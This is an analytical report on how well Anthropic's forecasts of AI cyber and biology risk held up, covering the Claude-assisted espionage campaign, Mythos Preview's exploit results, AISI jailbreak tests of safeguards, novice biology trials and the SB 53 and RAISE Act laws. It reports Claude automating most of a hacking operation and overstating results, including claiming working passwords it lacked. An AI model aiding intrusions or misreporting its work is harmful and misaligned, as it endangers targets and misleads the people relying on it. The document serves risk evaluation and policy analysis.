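Anthropic presented the SWE-bench scores as evidence about "cyber capabilities". This assumed that a model good at repairing software will also be good at attacking it. The assumption is plausible, since both involve reading unfamiliar code, finding where it goes wrong and trying things until something works.

But in SWE-bench, somebody has already noticed the bug and described it. An attacker often has to find a flaw that nobody has reported, then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make software do something its designers never intended. The attacker may then have to get from one machine to another without anyone noticing. SWE-bench doesn't test any of these skills.

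Anthropic's more direct evidence was its Frontier Red Team's unpublished finding that models could already "assist" with many of the tasks involved in cyberattacks. "Assist" could mean explaining an error message to a beginner or saving an expert a week of work. To show how much the models helped, the team would have had to specify who was attempting which tasks and how well they did with only a search engine. Because the finding was unpublished, readers had to trust a company that was sincerely worried about its models but also had a commercial interest in people thinking them powerful.

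The UK AI Security Institute later gave a less impressive picture of the period's models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from spring 2026, it wrote that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". (Anthropic had cited the institute's work on biology and chemistry under its former name, the AI Safety Institute.) Both accounts may be right, because a model can help with many tasks even if it can't finish most of them alone.

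Anthropic's research in 2026 provided a much better test of the link between fixing software and attacking it. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 78% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, but it was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero.

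Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, was good at both. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the company had not explicitly trained it to attack software. They attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

If they are right, Anthropic was also right in 2024, because models that got better at coding did eventually get better at cyberattacks. But SWE-bench was a poor guide to when this would happen. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49% to around 80% in sixteen months, and at the end of that time one of the leading models could still hardly write an exploit, though another model could within weeks.

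### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets were about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80 to 90% of the operation.

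In October 2024 Anthropic predicted that the next generation of models would be more useful to attackers because those models would be able to plan over long, multi-step tasks. If its account of the campaign is accurate, the prediction came true in about a year.

The news site SiliconANGLE reported that account cautiously in *Anthropic reveals first reported 'AI-orchestrated cyber espionage' campaign using Claude* (2025), attributing the main claims to the company and calling the hackers "alleged" state-sponsored ones. This was sensible, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude had done. Another reason for caution is that the disclosure made Claude look powerful and Anthropic's security team look alert, though few companies want to announce that foreign spies have been using their product.

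The figure of 80 to 90% is also easy to over-read because it depends on how one divides an attack into steps. If Claude carried out hundreds of routine steps while people made a few crucial decisions, most of the work was automated, but the attack still depended on people. Anthropic reported that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it didn't, so the hackers had to check its claims.

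The campaign is weak evidence of uplift for beginners, because a state-sponsored group presumably already knows how to break into a network. The group mostly gained labour from Claude, which would let the same number of people attack more targets. That is a real risk, but a different one from an amateur gaining the abilities of a spy agency.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most striking evidence came on 7 April 2026, 23 days before the deadline, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to roughly fifty companies and other organisations so they could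 repair important software before others had similar models.

The biggest change was in writing exploits. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had since fixed. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Carlini and colleagues also described Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is a clear case of uplift, and in some ways more alarming than the espionage case. But it is still an anecdote, because the researchers did not say how many engineers had tried or compare them with a group using an older model.

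At first, outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some, Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of its findings, which would let it prove later that it had them in April. This was an improvement on October 2024, when it had offered no way to check its red-team claim.

#### What independent testers found

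The AI Security Institute's own tests included "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute had also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, running from first exploration to full control, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Results were still improving at the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

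The simulation was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was defending the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute had given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but that nobody could say for sure how it would fare against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than the industrial part.

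In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which got further than the earlier one. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. According to the news site The Decoder, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though two models are not enough to establish a new one.

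#### Was it hype?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

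The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 also depended on the benchmark. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which looks like steady progress rather than a leap. A model can pass a CyberGym task by crashing a program, given a description of the flaw. The gap was much wider, 181 to 2, in the Firefox experiment, which required a working exploit.

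Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one major organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than the average for 2025. However, Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at this than the AI tools they already had.

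So the sceptics had a point about finding flaws, but not about exploiting them. Anthropic's later figures also suggest that the model tended to overrate the flaws it found. In April, human experts agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 apparent flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

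That still left more than a thousand serious flaws in software that other systems depend on. Of 530 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, which seems reasonable, since developers can check code before releasing it. Until the flaws were fixed, though, anyone with a similar model could find them too.

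### How well the cyber forecast held

Anthropic's forecast of real cyber risks within two to three years of July 2023 held up well on timing. The espionage campaign became public after 28 months and Mythos Preview after 33, both before the three years ended in July 2026. Helping an untrained engineer produce a working exploit overnight is well beyond what a search engine can do, and the UK institute's tests make it hard to dismiss Mythos Preview's abilities as marketing.

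The timing was also fairly close. Someone reviewing the evidence in February 2026 would have found an espionage case that rested largely on Anthropic's own account, and a leading Claude model that could barely write an exploit.

Anthropic's forecast was about what models could do, so the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 came out without causing a catastrophe doesn't refute it. Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and admitted in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The lack of a catastrophe that spring is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if anyone could have used Mythos Preview.

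Small open-weight models are a harder problem for Anthropic's 2024 proposal. According to Epoch AI, the start-up AISLE claims that some of them can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it, and neither is an attack. But Anthropic wanted rules for the most capable models, and such rules would do little to stop an attacker who only needed a smaller one.

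## The science and biology evidence, and what followed

Anthropic gave two pieces of public evidence that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to build: a rise in scores on a science exam called GPQA, and a British government test of what models knew about biology and chemistry. Both measured knowledge rather than uplift, meaning how much a model would help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic conceded that uplift was still small.

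### A science exam that resists search engines

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field then tried to answer them. So did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely. These non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and got only 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

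AI companies usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most of the non-experts got wrong. One of the exam's creators explained the other requirement in a post on New York University's website. A question qualified if both experts who checked it got it right, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Some faulty questions probably remain, because an expert can pick the intended answer for the wrong reason.

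The scores in the October 2024 statement all come from Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 38.8% when the exam came out in November 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 59.4% in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 got 77.3% that September. This is a better series than the one for SWE-bench, because the questions stayed the same. Epoch AI has found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely match those from its independent tests.

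If anything, the raw scores understate the change, because a model that guesses every answer still gets about a quarter of them right. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4 knew about 18% of the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% and o1 70%.

The weakness of this evidence is its relevance. Anthropic cited the scores in a paragraph about CBRN weapons, but much of the exam has little to do with them. One question that drew complaints online was about quantum computing. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company broke down its results by subject, with its earlier model GPT-4o for comparison:

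| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| All of Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% |

The only mix of subjects that fits both columns is about 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology. o1's lead over GPT-4o in biology therefore amounts to one or two questions. The gain in chemistry was large, but GPQA Diamond was almost useless for tracking progress in biology, the subject of Anthropic's 2023 warning.

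### Two scores for human experts

Anthropic gave the human experts' score as 81.2%, which put them ahead of o1. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, identifies this as the score of the experts who validated the questions. Their answers had also decided which questions went into Diamond. A question that both experts got wrong was unlikely to get in, so the selection raised their score. Across all the questions the exam's creators collected, the experts got 65% right, or 74% counting those where they admitted to a slip.

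OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to take the exam. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress excerpted, and OpenAI has since used 70% as its human baseline. This is the fairer comparison, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low baseline for its new model. By this measure, o1 had already overtaken the experts when Anthropic published figures that placed it behind them. Anthropic's choice of baseline therefore made its case look slightly weaker than it was, whereas its choices with SWE-bench had made the progress look greater.

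The choice soon stopped mattering as scores rose. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024, and the best result reached 93% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, leads Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI no longer gives the exam to new models. A few of the nine missed questions may well be faulty. The creator who wrote the NYU post warned that, near the top, a higher score may increasingly mean that a model is better at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

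OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that beating the experts on this exam did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

### What the British testers found in 2024

The other evidence was more relevant because the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) had chosen its questions with security in mind. According to *Our fourth progress report*, AISI ran the tests in April 2024 on five publicly available models. AISI (2024) described the results in an update that May, identifying the models only by colour.

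AISI used more than 600 unpublished questions on biology and chemistry, and the models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. Some questions were worded as a beginner might ask them, with misconceptions the model had to notice. Others were worded like a specialist's, with heavy jargon. For comparison, the institute gave samples of the questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.

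Most of the models did about as well as the experts. One was slightly weaker, and another gave incomplete answers more often. Results also varied by topic. One model beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology, but some models invented commands when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

AISI concluded that people could use the models to obtain "expert-level knowledge about biology and chemistry". Anthropic quoted this accurately but left out how limited the comparison with human experts was. At most 19 experts took part. Two answered the basic biology questions, eleven shared the advanced biology questions, and three answered each of the other two sets. AISI also described these tests as "focused on knowledge retrieval" and wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. It was still running its first experiments on how much a model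 helps people carry out tasks.

Anthropic also left out evidence that would have strengthened its case, which was that safety training did little to protect whatever dangerous knowledge the models had. AISI had tried simple jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round that training, and every model it attacked answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not make answers to harmless questions much less accurate, so the answers to the harmful ones were probably not much worse either.

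### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Someone with expert-level answers is still a long way from having a weapon. They would have to obtain materials and equipment, do delicate work by hand over a long period, and notice when it was going wrong. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone was "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher can give.

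Models have since moved somewhat beyond answering questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has failed. These percentages are relative to the experts' scores, which were only 38% on the biology questions and 44% on biology troubleshooting, so the best models scored roughly 60% and 80%.

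AISI also tested whether models helped people without a scientific background write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates would differ by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. That would still be a large uplift, but only in writing a plan.

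The institute reported that novices in its internal studies could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It had not yet published the details. More motivated novices may have used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway, so this correlation doesn't prove that the model caused their success.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

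By then, Anthropic had already decided that it could no longer rely on its basic safeguards. It announced the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standards, on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection. Its scaling policy put the burden of proof on the company, so being unable to rule out the risk was enough reason to apply the protections. The company added that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

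Anthropic called the decision proactive, which is a little generous, since the company's own policy required it without a clear test result. Anthropic did prepare early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that work on the safeguards began even though the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cited a blunter account from TIME, in which safety evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build bioweapons.

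The main new defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous biology, chemistry and nuclear content. Anthropic wanted to stop people from extracting long chains of useful instructions, rather than single facts that anyone could look up. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are so large that copying them under these limits could take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

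This also suggested that at least one developer could operate under ASL-3. There had been no such evidence in October 2024, when no Anthropic model had needed the standard's expensive safeguards. Anthropic now reported that the classifiers added only moderately to its computing costs, and it kept selling its most capable model with them in place.

AISI tested how well such defences work by comparing two leading companies' systems, which it did not name and which were released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological requests on the earlier system, and more than seven hours on the later one, about forty times the effort. A beginner would presumably take much longer. But AISI did find a jailbreak, as it had for every system it had tested.

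OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, which triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies acted because their test results were no longer reassuring. Those results are a good reason for caution, but they don't measure how much the models helped anyone.

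### The trial with 153 novices

The best published measurement comes from an experiment at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The experiment ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

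All 153 participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 in one group could use the internet, including Google and YouTube, but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants then worked on their own in a stocked laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it.

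Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in research. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each had come from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference on any single task when they counted everyone who had started.

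This null result is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anybody in either group finished. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it does little to show that the models made no difference.

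The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got there about six days sooner.
- Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was significant.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.
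- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues did the pooled analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still useful because the upper end of its estimate makes a tenfold improvement on the average task look very unlikely.

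The participants' experience was consistent with these results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got details wrong in the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. By the end, people with AI thought it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them. Unlike in AISI's studies, heavy AI users did no better than light users at growing cells.

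The trial only partly tests Anthropic's CBRN threshold. Its participants were much like the people with a basic technical background whom the policy describes, but the policy allows them up to a year, and beginners might get more out of a model in that time. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, which is help a real attacker would not have. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, especially as models and people's skill in using them improve.

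### Why the biology forecast is harder to settle

Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months before the start of its forecast period, July 2025 to July 2026. This was also consistent with Amodei's remark in November 2024 that he would not be surprised to need ASL-3 in 2025. It is fairly weak confirmation, because the company that made the forecast also ran the tests and decided what they meant.

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability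 in advance.

There is much less public evidence on uplift. The novice trial ended in August 2025, near the start of the forecast period, so it cannot show how much a model from the spring of 2026 would have helped a beginner. A single trial also cannot show whether Anthropic was right that uplift was "growing rapidly". That would require repeating the experiment with newer models and finding a bigger effect. Rising exam scores are a poor substitute, because the models in the trial were already strong on biology benchmarks and their users still mostly failed.

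At the April 2026 deadline, the biology forecast had less evidence behind it than the cyber one. There was good reason to think that leading models without safeguards might help an amateur with a biological weapon, and two of their developers had acted on that possibility. But nobody had publicly shown that the help was large enough to matter in a laboratory.

The difference is partly due to what researchers can safely test. When Mythos Preview writes an exploit, an engineer can run it on an isolated computer and see whether it works. Nobody can responsibly ask a volunteer to make a biological weapon, so biologists use harmless substitutes and argue about how closely they resemble the real thing. Waiting for conclusive proof would make more sense for cyberattacks than for biology, where the proof might come only from an attack.

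## California and New York, the state laws enacted in time

By 30 April 2026, two American states had enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, but companies do not have to comply with it until 1 January 2027.

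California also met the earlier of Anthropic's two dates. Newsom signed SB 53 about a month before 31 October 2025, the end of the "next year" that the company had called critical.

### How a liability bill became a disclosure law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a better approach. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, recalled on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* that the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

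Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had reported. At first it contained only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group's final report, published in June, recommended what the group called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their safety practices and others have some way to check them. On 9 July Wiener announced that he was adding disclosure duties based on the report, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

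Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law, under which a company that skipped its safety testing could be held liable if something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he told the podcast, so SB 53 was largely a transparency law. The new bill did not ban releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, nor did it require developers to take reasonable care or to be able to shut their models down.

SB 1047 included a requirement for outside audits that never became law. An earlier version of SB 53, analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required annual outside audits, but legislators removed the provision before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

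The bill included several changes Anthropic had requested without success the year before. It gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, limited the new whistleblower protections to employees, and dropped the identity checks on cloud-computing customers. It also removed the state's power to sue a company merely because its precautions were inadequate, a power that had been Anthropic's main objection in July 2024.

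### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses while answering. The revenue test brings the law closer to regulating companies rather than models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. But a well-funded start-up could train a leading model before its revenue reached the threshold, and would escape the main duties.

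SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The last condition apparently excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang closely directed the model, even though people using AI for cyberattacks was one of the two main dangers in Anthropic's statement.

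A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The required framework is very close to Anthropic's RSP. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

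When they release a new model, all covered developers must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in the "system card" that most of them already publish. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

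Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it is using internally. This goes beyond Anthropic's 2024 request, which was only for published policies and evaluations.

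SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this limit to late amendments. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. That law would cover an engineer who reported a breach of SB 53, but not one who reported something dangerous but legal.

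Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because it was 10 per cent of a training cost that had to exceed $100 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties faces no fine under it.

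### Whether a weak framework is unlawful

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to break its own framework, but probably allows that framework to be weak. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject and sets no minimum standard. A framework stating that the company hires outside assessors when it sees fit would seem to comply. Before the final vote, the Assembly committee pointed out in its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

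Wiener accepted this on the podcast. He said a company with no safety policy would only have to say so, and he expected embarrassment to deter nearly all companies from doing that. The enacted law is stricter for large developers, which must write and implement a framework of some kind. Smaller developers must disclose only basic facts about each model, though Wiener thought they had to disclose a summary of their safety policy.

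This design makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one. If a company's framework commits it to a particular test before every release, skipping the test could cost $1 million, but a promise to take "a risk-based approach" is very hard to break. SB 53 therefore leaves room for very weak policies, which Anthropic had warned about in October 2024, and relies on reputation to discourage them.

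The checks on accuracy are a little better. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Whistleblowers can report a lie, and the redacted material will still exist if the Attorney General seeks it. However, the law gives no official the right to examine a model or repeat a company's tests.

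Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more generous in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They say the law's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. They also write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that much of the verification does not exist yet.

### Why Anthropic endorsed it

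Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company still wanted a federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had described this backstop role for the states in October 2024.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for supporting SB 53. The bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that Anthropic thought had spoiled SB 1047, and it would stop companies from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would largely formalise what the company and several rivals were already doing.

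If the leading companies already had the policies SB 53 required, the law would add little to their burden, and it would bind any that later wanted to drop those policies. Anthropic had made roughly this case for turning RSPs into law. But it also means that SB 53 did not, by itself, require much new safety work from the companies most likely to build a dangerous model. Because the bill demanded little of Anthropic, the company's endorsement is weaker evidence of its willingness to accept regulation than support for a more demanding bill would have been.

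Anthropic said that SB 53's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that companies should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Anthropic did not list the lack of audits as a shortcoming, although in its 2024 statement it had asked for "some mechanism" to verify what companies publish.

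Anthropic ended the announcement by asking whether society would develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". It had made the same argument ten months earlier, but this time it was supporting a specific bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, but New York took much longer to settle the text. The June version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

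Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, 34 days before the deadline.

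| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage, besides 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model posing unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
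| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| In force | – | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the lower penalties and later start as ways to bring New York closer to California and give companies time to prepare. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, had already called the deal Hochul announced in December narrower and less punitive than the June bill. According to Davis Polk, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, as in California. They must also file disclosures with the state.

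The most important difference is that New York's amended act creates an office to run the system within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and gives it power to write rules. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), regards some of the act's provisions as a marked departure from California's law despite the shared definitions. A regulator with a staff and rule-making power could ask for more detail as the technology changes, which Anthropic had found missing in SB 53, but it could also ask for a lot of paperwork. Nobody can tell which will happen until the office has issued rules and companies have had to follow them.

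### How the two laws compare with what Anthropic asked for

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies publish a safety policy? | Yes, covering capability thresholds and safeguards | Yes, on similar terms |
| Must they publish test results? | Yes, in summary, with each new model | Yes, on similar terms |
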